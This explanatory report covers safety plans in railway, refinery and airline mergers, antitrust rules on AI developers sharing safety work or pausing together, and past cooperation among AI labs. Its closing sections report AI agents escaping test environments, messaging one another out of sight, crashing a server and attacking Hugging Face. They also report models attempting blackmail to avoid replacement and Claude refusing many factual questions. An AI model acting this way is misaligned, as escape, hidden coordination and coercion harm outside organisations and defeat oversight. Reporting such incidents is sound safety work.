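Union Pacific took over Southern Pacific, another large railway in the American West, in September 1996. On 22 June 1997 two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Devine, Texas, killing two crew members and two unidentified people who may have been riding on one of the trains. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision and Derailment of Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* examines the dispatcher's workload and how well managers supervised dispatchers and their training. In July a collision in Kansas killed an engineer. In August four unattended locomotives moving at about 60 miles an hour hit a train leaving a yard in Fort Worth and killed two more employees.

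The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, sent as many as 80 federal and state inspectors to the railway for two weeks from 23 August. After two more collisions, it sent another 87 for a week in November. The FRA concluded there was a "fundamental breakdown" in some of the basic procedures for running trains safely.

The inspectors found too few train crews in some places and a poor system for assigning them. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators to Monitor Safety at Union Pacific Railroad* described exhausted crews working long overtime. The dispatchers, who direct trains from Omaha, were overworked and undertrained, and they and their supervisors had fallen into unsafe practices. Attitudes to safety varied across the merged company, and managers were concentrating on efficiency.

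Much of this followed from how Union Pacific carried out the merger. According to the Federal Railroad Administration and Surface Transportation Board's *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, Acquisitions of Control* (1998), it cut at least 1,500 jobs and paid experienced Southern Pacific staff to leave. It then sent its own crews over lines whose operating rules they had not learned. The people who left took their tacit knowledge of those lines with them. The two railways also had incompatible computer databases.

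Burlington Northern and Santa Fe, which had merged into BNSF a year earlier, had similar trouble. BNSF told staff to identify trains by the letters "BNSF" and the locomotive's number, but the two old railways had used some of the same numbers, so two locomotives could have the same name. BNSF also kept using both railways' rules without explaining its policies across the whole network, which left dispatchers and crews confused about whose rules applied.

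### How much of the damage came from merging?

Only a merger could have caused some of these problems, such as the duplicate locomotive names. The job cuts are harder to classify, because a railway can cut staff without merging. But companies usually justify mergers partly by expected savings, which puts pressure on managers to close offices and remove posts quickly.

Other problems predated the mergers. In February 1996, soon after the BNSF merger, a freight train derailed at Cajon Pass in California, killing two of its crew. A device that should have let the engineer apply the brakes from the rear of the train had not worked properly. The FRA blamed poor communication between field staff and headquarters, but it also found that before the merger Burlington Northern had not made sure crews used the devices correctly. The Devine collision happened on a line that Union Pacific owned before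 it bought Southern Pacific, so unfamiliar track does not explain it, although an overloaded dispatching centre might.

Accidents also happened at railways that were not absorbing a rival. The Federal Railroad Administration (1997) was equally concerned about a fatal accident that June at CSX, which had not yet taken over its share of the railway Conrail. It suspected gaps in train control at both companies, although rail safety overall was still improving.

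### The plan that merging railways must file

When CSX and Norfolk Southern applied in 1997 to divide Conrail between them, the FRA found that neither had explained how it would do so safely. At the FRA's request, the Surface Transportation Board, which approves railway mergers, ordered both companies to write detailed safety plans. In 2002 the two agencies made such plans mandatory whenever one of the largest railways merges with another, or takes over a medium-sized one and combines their operations.

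The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, and Acquisitions* (2002) lists twelve subjects that a plan must cover.

| Area | Subjects |
|---|---|
| People | Corporate culture, training, number of staff in each kind of job |
| Running trains | Operating practices (including drug tests, engineers' certificates and working hours), dispatching |
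| Equipment | Locomotives and cars, signals, track and bridges, planned investment |
| Dangers to the public | Hazardous cargo, road crossings |
| Computers | Exchange of data on trains, dispatching, emergency stops and hazardous cargo |

For each subject, the railways must describe how they differ and how they will reconcile their rules. They must then set out the changes step by step, with a timetable and the staff and money for each, and show how they will comply with safety law.

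The section on culture must explain how the railways' cultures lead to different practices and how the merged company will arrive at the best ones. The agencies' 1998 draft included management's "attitudes" in its definition of culture. The final definition drops attitudes and covers the commitments, directives and practices of ordinary employees as well as management. Inspectors can check practices more easily than attitudes, but staff can follow good procedures mechanically, as the IAEA's nuclear advisers warned.

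The FRA approves a plan if it is clear and complete and gives "a reasonable assurance of safety at every step". It can penalise a railway that departs from its approved plan, and it monitors the work for up to five years. It cannot veto the merger itself, which is the board's decision.

Some railways opposed the rule. Guilford, a smaller company, argued that unsafe operations cost money, so merging railways already had enough reason to be careful. The industry's trade association preferred flexible guidelines and feared that officials would manage the details. The FRA replied in the Federal Register (2002) that it could not enforce a plan it had never approved. Union Pacific's experience also counts against Guilford's argument. The railway failed to plan its merger well despite having a strong financial reason to do so, and it reported losses of more than $900 million from service problems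 in the first nine months of 1998.

### Union Pacific tries again

Union Pacific now wants to buy Norfolk Southern, which runs trains in the eastern United States, in an $85 billion deal. Bloomberg Government's *Union Pacific Signals Resubmitted Merger Bid Coming By April 30* (2026) reports that the Surface Transportation Board rejected the first application in January 2026 because it lacked necessary details. The railways reapplied on 30 April with a new safety plan. The board accepted that application in May but put the case on hold until it had more information (Surface Transportation Board, *STB Accepts UP-NS Merger Application for Consideration*, 2026).

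The case resumed on 18 August, and Union Pacific (2026) announced in September that the board had unanimously refused opponents' requests to dismiss it. The board has since begun its environmental review (Progressive Railroading, *STB begins environmental review of UP-NS merger*), which includes the safety plan and the FRA's comments on it. The board had not ruled on the merger by late 2026.

Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's *Safety Integration Plan* (2026) allows about three years for most of the work. The two networks meet at cities such as Chicago and Memphis but overlap little, so the companies expect fewer problems than in mergers meant to eliminate overlapping operations. They forecast creating more than twice as many safety-related jobs as they abolish, and they promise to keep affected posts until the related changes are complete. Keeping that promise would avoid one of the main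 mistakes of 1996.

The plan is weaker on culture. The companies say that Union Pacific relies on systems and measurements, while Norfolk Southern puts people first and encourages them to speak up. They conclude that both have "a deep-rooted commitment to safety", but say little about where these differences might cause trouble. They will start a joint hazard analysis only after the takeover and expect to finish it in the third year, although they plan to introduce common operating rules in the first. The timetable names the department responsible for each task but gives no staffing or budget.

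### BP's inherited refineries

BP merged with the American oil company Amoco at the end of 1998 and bought another, ARCO, in 2000. On 23 March 2005 workers restarting a unit at a former Amoco refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured.

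The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found causes from before and after the merger. Amoco had replaced the vent equipment in 1997 without connecting it to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely. The refinery's maintenance spending had also fallen during the 1990s, mostly under Amoco. BP then ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed costs in 1999, and in 2002 it passed up a chance to add a flare.

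The merger itself did harm in a different way. Amoco had a central group for process safety, the work of preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP dismantled the group and left much of its work to individual business units. BP had inherited a dangerous refinery, removed some of the people most likely to notice the danger, and reduced the money available to fix it. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the explosion, which might have happened under Amoco too.

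BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The panel interviewed and surveyed staff, and reported in January 2007 that BP had not created a common process safety culture and that each refinery still had its own.

Staff at the Cherry Point refinery, in Washington State, worked in a very open and trusting environment, and the environment at Carson, in California, was generally good. Both refineries had come from ARCO. The panel did not find the same trust at Texas City or Whiting, which had come from Amoco, or at Toledo, which had come from Sohio. BP had fully owned Sohio since 1987.

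The panel found a better safety culture at the ARCO refineries than at Toledo. If a recent merger were the main cause of a weak safety culture, the reverse should have been true. Five refineries are too few to prove much, and the panel was not investigating the cause of the explosion. But the pattern suggests a site can keep its old habits, good or bad, for years after its owner changes.

The panel also criticised BP for treating low injury rates as evidence that it was controlling the risk of a major accident. Falls and cuts happen often enough to count every month, but their number is a poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern likewise cite Union Pacific's low injury rate as evidence of a strong safety culture, though they also cite a drop in derailments, which is more relevant to major accidents.

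### One certificate for two airlines

When one US airline takes over another, the two must keep flying under separate certificates from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) until it is satisfied that they can operate as one. The FAA checks each airline's manuals, training, maintenance and senior safety staff.

The airlines first agree a transition plan with the FAA and compare their manuals. They then write common procedures for flying, maintenance and dispatching, and train staff in stages while inspectors watch. They usually combine their booking systems after receiving the single certificate, and agreements that let the two groups of pilots fly together can take years longer.

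| Merger | Takeover | Single certificate | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta and Northwest | October 2008 | December 2009 | 14 |
| United and Continental | October 2010 | November 2011 | 14 |
| American and US Airways | December 2013 | April 2015 | 16 |
| Alaska and Virgin America | December 2016 | January 2018 | 13 |
| Alaska and Hawaiian | September 2024 | October 2025 | 13 |

Merging Hawaiian and Alaska took no longer than the earlier mergers, even though Hawaiian flew large Airbus jets across the Pacific and Alaska mainly flew Boeing 737s within North America. Crews can follow a common set of procedures without every crew flying every type of aircraft.

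### Steps for joining two safety systems

The same four steps help in all three industries. The companies should map their differences, choose one rule for each hazard, keep both systems running during the change, and name who can stop work.

Differences in written rules are the easiest to map. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, for example, have begun planning a side-by-side analysis of their critical rules. But reading the rules would not have revealed the lack of trust at Texas City or the poor habits at Emergent's vaccine plant. The Baker Panel learned more by asking workers confidentially at every site. Companies planning a merger could do the same before they decide whose practices to keep.

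For each hazard, the merged organisation often adopts the buyer's rule by default. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern expect to use the General Code of Operating Rules, which Union Pacific and most other American railways already follow. They also plan to adopt Union Pacific's approach to training, track maintenance and road crossings, with improvements from Norfolk Southern. Using the buyer's rules is quick and clear, but a buyer can easily mistake its own habits for the best ones. BP, for example, had more to learn from the ARCO refineries it bought than they had to learn from its own refinery in Toledo.

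Two systems can run side by side safely only if everyone knows which one applies. BNSF kept both sets of rules and confused its staff. The new plan keeps Norfolk Southern's employees on their existing rules until they have trained on the new ones. The railways will also keep separate dispatching systems at first and begin installing a single one in the third year. Even a late change can go badly, as it did after Canadian Pacific took control of Kansas City Southern in 2023. Two years later, when Canadian Pacific moved Kansas City Southern's American lines to its own computer systems, trains in several southern states suffered long delays.

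The railway rule's greatest weakness is that it does not require the companies to name anyone who can halt the integration. It does require their plan to cover how staff exchange information about emergency stops. Union Pacific encourages workers to intervene when a colleague is about to do something unsafe, which is useful on the track but doesn't give a dispatcher the power to postpone a new computer system.

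Airline mergers have a clearer check because the FAA can withhold the merged carrier's single operating certificate. Employees have less power to delay changes. In 2011 the pilots' union at United sued to delay new procedures, arguing that computer lessons were inadequate training, but a federal judge refused. A merging company could settle such disputes faster by letting one safety official, who is not on the team responsible for the deadline, postpone any step.

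### Do safety plans prevent accidents?

There is little direct evidence that safety plans make mergers safer. CSX and Norfolk Southern had approved plans when they divided Conrail in 1999, yet their chief executives told the board that they had run into operational and safety difficulties. Computer problems left some trains without proper documents for hazardous cargo, and Norfolk Southern's trains blocked many road crossings in Ohio for long periods. The plans may have prevented worse problems, but nobody can compare the result with the same merger without them.

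The rule has had few tests. Canadian Pacific's takeover of Kansas City Southern is the only merger between two of the largest railways to go ahead since 2002. Airlines have merged more often, but fatal crashes are so rare that several mergers would probably pass without one even if the certificate process did nothing.

Some of the FRA's evidence is also weak. In 1998 it cited Wisconsin Central, a regional railway that had bought a neighbour and used managers to run trains because it was short of staff. The agency said the accident rate had not changed, but by its own figures the rate fell 24 per cent, from 13.79 to 10.54 accidents per million train miles.

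When the FRA estimated the rule's benefits, it admitted that it could not say for certain which accidents poor planning had caused. It thought a plan would very probably have prevented at least one of the accidents that followed the Union Pacific merger. It assumed this would have avoided two deaths and $600,000 in damage, and valued the total benefit at $6 million or more. That estimate is an informed guess based on one railway.

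Even so, a plan does not need to be very effective to be worth writing. The FRA put the cost at $300,000 to $800,000 for a large railway. If preventing one such accident is worth $6 million, a plan pays for itself when it has a 5 to 13 per cent chance of preventing one. This calculation leaves out the cost of merging more slowly, which may be much larger than that of writing the plan. But Union Pacific's losses in 1998 show how expensive a hurried merger can be.

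## Does competition law let rivals pool research?

American law permits most joint research among rivals and most sharing of safety findings. Rivals usually don't need a regulator's approval to pool research, as they usually would to merge, but someone may sue them later for restricting competition. An agreement to slow down is much riskier, even if its purpose is safety.

### How American courts judge agreements between competitors

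The Sherman Act of 1890 bans every agreement "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, using two main tests. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are normally illegal per se, meaning that a court will condemn them without considering the competitors' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

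A joint laboratory would normally come under the rule of reason, because its members combine their work to produce something new. So would an exchange of safety findings, as long as the companies leave out prices, customers and launch dates, since sharing those could help them avoid competing. A pause is harder to defend because it looks like an agreement to limit output. In the government's view, the American carmakers' joint work on exhaust devices became unlawful once they agreed to hold the devices back.

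The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the law. State attorneys general can also sue, and so can companies and consumers, who normally receive three times their losses if they win. An assurance from one federal agency therefore removes only part of the risk.

### Protection in wars and emergencies

American companies had their strongest protection from antitrust law during the Second World War. Under a law of June 1942, the chairman of the War Production Board could, after consulting the Attorney General, certify that something he had asked companies to do was in the public interest. After that, nobody, including a private competitor, could bring an antitrust case over it. But some of the penicillin companies began sharing their findings long before they had formal clearance.

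The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, offers a more limited version. Section 708 lets the government bring companies together to make voluntary agreements that support national defence. Members can defend against an antitrust claim by showing that they were carrying out the agreement. In return, they must accept official supervision and keep records. The Attorney General must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies.

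The law defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so it might cover some AI risks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a legal survey by a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests studying the law for this purpose. But companies can use section 708 only if the government wants the agreement.

### What registering a research venture gives

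Research partners can use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act without an emergency or an official sponsor. Congress passed the first version in 1984 because companies feared that joint research would bring lawsuits, and extended it to production in 1993. The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws.

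Members that also notify the Justice Department and the FTC reduce the damages they could owe. If a court found that their venture had cost customers $100 million, they would normally pay $300 million. If they had filed a notice, they would pay $100 million, plus interest and legal costs. The drug companies in the AIDS collaboration of the 1990s filed such notices.

The agencies can still sue a venture that has filed, and so can anyone it harms, because filing does not give it official approval. The government also publishes the members' names and the venture's general purpose, which some companies may prefer to keep private.

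The Act also excludes much of what a pause would require. It does not protect agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, and it generally does not protect limits on the research members do outside the venture. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process.

The Act's main protection is also limited to people making or carrying out a contract. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that researchers who find a weakness in several companies' models may need to talk before lawyers can draft a contract. Companies could partly solve this by signing a general research agreement in advance, but they would have to predict what they would need to discuss.

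### The antibody letter of 2020

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department may reply in a review letter that it has no present intention of suing, that it will sue, or that it declines to say.

In July 2020 the department answered a request from Eli Lilly and its partner AbCellera, along with Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK. The six companies wanted to speed up production of antibody treatments for COVID-19. Antibodies are made in specialised factories, and companies had to prepare capacity before they knew whose treatment would work. The six proposed to share information about their factories, capacity and supplies, but promised not to exchange prices. The department said it did not intend to challenge the plan.

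That September, Amgen agreed to help make Lilly's antibody, which American regulators authorised for emergency use in November. The two companies might have made this deal without the letter, since competitors often manufacture for one another. But the letter let a larger group discuss production capacity before anyone knew who would need help.

The department and the FTC had promised to answer pandemic requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Ordinary requests often take months, according to Just Security. Even after a favourable letter, the department can change its mind and private plaintiffs can still sue.

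The antibody request was fairly easy to approve because the companies wanted to increase output during a recognised emergency and would still compete on the treatments. AI developers that asked to pause together would be proposing to reduce output, and they would first have to persuade officials that there was an emergency.

### What could AI developers share?

Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation between AI developers would survive a legal challenge. The table applies his analysis to the main types.

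| What the developers do | Likely treatment | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test one another's models, or build models for testing together | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Access to unreleased models may reveal commercial plans |
| Report incidents and near misses to one another | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Reports may include details about customers |
| Exchange safety methods | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Staff may also discuss prices or release dates |
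| Write common safety standards | Rule of reason | Members may choose standards that hurt smaller rivals |
| Set a minimum price to pay for safety work | Illegal in itself | A good purpose is no defence |
| Agree to stay out of one another's markets | Illegal in itself | Even an informal understanding may count |
| Agree to pause development | Possibly illegal in itself | A court may see a limit on output |

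The companies have still been cautious about activities near the top of the table. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified about its members' response to distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs. According to Just Security, he said antitrust concerns had made members "fairly conservative" even about discussing how to detect it. They had not discussed how to counter it at all.

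Much of the evidence that competition law discourages cooperation comes from the companies and people who work with them. The companies have other reasons not to cooperate, including commercial rivalry and personal dislike, and legal risk is easier to cite in public. But their fear of legal risk is plausible, because a company's lawyer will be blamed if a conversation with a rival leads to a lawsuit and will get little credit if it prevents an accident.

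### Could they agree to pause?

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that might design their own successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examined that idea using a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

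Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and similar models. Other developers learn of the result and also stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and add safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, with very different legal risks.

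In the loosest version, each developer decides alone whether to pause, though it may face public pressure. This carries little antitrust risk because the companies have not agreed to anything. But it may achieve little, since a company that stops alone lets others overtake it.

If the developers sign a contract to pause together, the legal risk is much greater. They would be promising one another not to develop or release certain products, and a court might rule that illegal without considering their reasons.

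Developers could instead each contract separately with the same outside auditor, which would run the tests and tell them all when to stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and has no discretion over the results. But one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. Courts have sometimes accepted limits on output when a product could not exist without them, as when sports teams agree on how many players to field. That comparison is weak because developers can sell AI models without agreeing to pause.

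In the fourth version, a law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not break competition law, because they are not making an agreement. A pause ordered by a government is therefore legally simpler than one companies arrange themselves.

The contract and auditor versions of a pause share a problem that better drafting can't easily fix. Developers will trust a pause only if it includes firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating. Those features would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had agreed to restrict output.

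Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

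Felstead acknowledges that judges might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. A pause could also be short and apply only to models that failed a test, whereas the engineers wanted to stop price competition altogether. But no court has ruled on such a pause, so the first developers to try one would risk years of litigation.

### Guidance from the agencies

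The enforcement agencies could reduce some of this uncertainty without waiting for Congress. In their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, they said they would generally not challenge partners with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less, or a research venture that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. Felstead doubts that either limit would have helped the leading AI developers.

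The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, opposed the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. A former FTC general counsel called the inquiry "timely and welcome" in a comment published by the Mercatus Center. Several research groups asked for guidance on AI safety or security.

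The agencies were still working on new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had apparently issued none by mid-November, when the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance, such as prompt review letters, would help. One expert warned that industries had long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

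Another panel member objected to letting officials weigh safety against lost competition at all, because that might bring many other social goals into antitrust cases. This expert still wanted guidance, partly because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But the main argument for legislation is that guidance would not stop private lawsuits.

### A targeted exemption

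Supporters of an exemption often cite cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and in 2015 Congress passed a law that explicitly protected such sharing.

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Just Security's article supports the bill and discloses that its authors' institute advised the sponsors. The bill lists six kinds of risk, including the theft or distillation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. It would let companies share information about these risks, help one another reduce them, and coordinate delays in developing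 or releasing models.

The last power goes well beyond the cybersecurity law. A single developer can already limit a release, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to a model for defensive work. If several developers agreed to restrict their releases, they might be illegally limiting output. The bill would let them make such agreements to slow distillation or to give the government more time to test new models.

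Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. They would also have to control other uses of the information they received and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law or was likely to increase the danger.

These conditions would make the exemption harder to abuse, but they might leave companies unsure whether it protects them. Almost any joint delay would help some members commercially, for example by giving a lagging company time to catch up, so a plaintiff could argue that safety was not the delay's only purpose.

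Earlier in the year, senators had also sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI through the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

### Do developers need an exemption?

The dispute became public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly supported the proposals that day.

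Altman added that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. That statement does not rule out that some forms of coordination need an exemption. Within days, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety steps, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four developers on 18 September. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they argued the executives had illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers did not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

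The subscribers will have to show that the executives reached an agreement, since companies do not break this law just by acting alike or supporting the same idea. Public statements made on the same day may be weak evidence of an agreement. But the subscribers sued within a week, which supports Amodei's concern about legal risk even if their claim fails.

Critics question the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).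 Law360 describes the requested exemption as broad, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

Altman's position is strongest for shared tests and incident reports, which existing law probably allows, and much weaker for a binding pause. The critics have reason to worry about a pause, because the leading companies could use one to protect their lead while smaller rivals ran out of money. A company can sincerely fear a disaster and still profit from a slowdown, so the terms of an exemption matter more than its supporters' motives.

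### How European law differs

European Union law also distinguishes agreements that are restrictive by their nature from those that are restrictive in their effects, but companies can try to justify either kind. To do so, they must prove four things: that the agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Companies could therefore defend a pause more fully in Europe than under the American per se rule.

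A 2023 EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Competitors generally qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent. Competitors above that threshold must assess their agreement individually. With a few exceptions, the exemption does not cover agreements that aim to limit output.

The European Commission has also punished companies for holding back technology. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. AI developers could reply that their pause would make products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement left the air dirtier than it might have been. Even so, the case shows that the Commission expects companies to compete on technical development.

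The EU's top competition official has argued that competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, so developers that sell in Europe would need to satisfy both American and EU rules.

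## What have AI developers pooled so far?

AI developers have tested one another's models, exchanged some warnings and agreed on the outline of common safety rules. They have not combined their main research, except at Google, which already owned both laboratories it merged. OpenAI once promised to help a rival under certain conditions, and its board considered merging with Anthropic in 2023, but neither led to joint work.

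### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In 2018, OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published a charter for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race without enough time for safety. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

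None of the penicillin or rubber companies promised, as OpenAI has, to abandon their own work for a rival's. But OpenAI's promise leaves every important judgement to OpenAI, including whether the other project is careful enough and whether it is ahead. Suppose OpenAI thought a rival had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and its own chance was 65 per cent. The rival would meet the typical trigger, yet OpenAI could reasonably say it expected to get there first. If several developers were this close, each could make the same argument and they would all keep racing.

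The charter's current status is unclear. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift away from long-term safety and towards economic benefits and the distribution of power. The new principles apparently don't include the promise to stop and assist.

But OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter, and may not be free to. In October 2025 it finished restructuring as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, one condition was that the corporation adopt the charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. In September 2026 the campaign asked OpenAI to confirm that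 it still stood by the promise and to explain how it would keep it. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI dropped the charter altogether, but they would find it much harder to show that the time to assist a rival had come.

### Google merges its two laboratories

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 and let it work largely apart from Google Brain, the research group Google had started in California. The two labs competed for computing power, staff and credit. DeepMind reportedly spent years asking for more independence, which Google refused in 2021.

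Google changed course after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 April 2023 it merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Jeff Dean, a founder of Google Brain, became Google's chief scientist. Google said that combining the staff and giving them its full computing resources would speed up their work. The merger was commercial, since the danger Google feared most was falling behind a competitor.

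Researchers from both laboratories built Gemini, a family of models Google released that December. Reporters described arguments over whose software to use, and some researchers complained that the merged laboratory put products first and made it harder to publish. Later versions of Gemini competed with OpenAI's best models. Google might have achieved this without a merger, since it already had the staff, data and computers, but it would probably have kept splitting them between two projects.

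This is the deepest pooling of AI research so far, and also the easiest kind to arrange, because Google owned both laboratories' secrets, employed all the researchers and could settle any dispute by order. Two independent companies would have none of these advantages.

### A merger proposal that lasted a few days

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the next few days, directors approached Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, about a merger and asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to replace Altman. News reports that week said he had declined both offers.

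Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, gave more detail in testimony for a later lawsuit. He said he had opposed the merger, other directors were more favourable, and the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Meanwhile, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. He was back within five days. Had the merger gone ahead, Anthropic might have gained OpenAI's model weights and documents but lost most of the people who understood them to Microsoft, because the board could not make them stay.

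### Sharing warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and potentially dangerous capabilities. The agreement does not cover model weights or training methods, and the Forum does not publish what members tell one another.

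OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited airlines as a precedent when describing the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal. But airlines supply routine flight data, which a neutral custodian can search for hazards nobody has noticed. The Forum's members apparently share only information about problems they have recognised and choose to report.

Not For Private Gain describes a 2026 incident at OpenAI that shows why this matters. Models in training learned to exploit their training environment and reach the internet without permission. In May, copies of the models working on separate tasks, known as agents, began leaving one another messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required".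 The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

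Other developers had similar, less severe problems. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta has also disclosed an incident. An early warning from any of them might have led the others to check their test environments, much as a warning about United's near miss could have helped TWA in 1974. But United knew that its crew had nearly hit a mountain, whereas OpenAI did not understand what its staff had seen in May, so an agreement to share warnings would not have helped until somebody recognised one.

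### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards that normally block harmful requests so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

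Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, behaved at least as well overall as its own models. OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as requests about drugs or weapons. In artificial scenarios, every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being replaced. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their developers' instructions well, even when users tried to override them. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, so they made few errors but were less helpful.

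The exercise was most useful for finding problems that a developer's own tests had missed. The results do not provide a fair ranking, because each company had developed its tests on its own models and knew better how to get them to behave well, and some scenarios were far from ordinary use.

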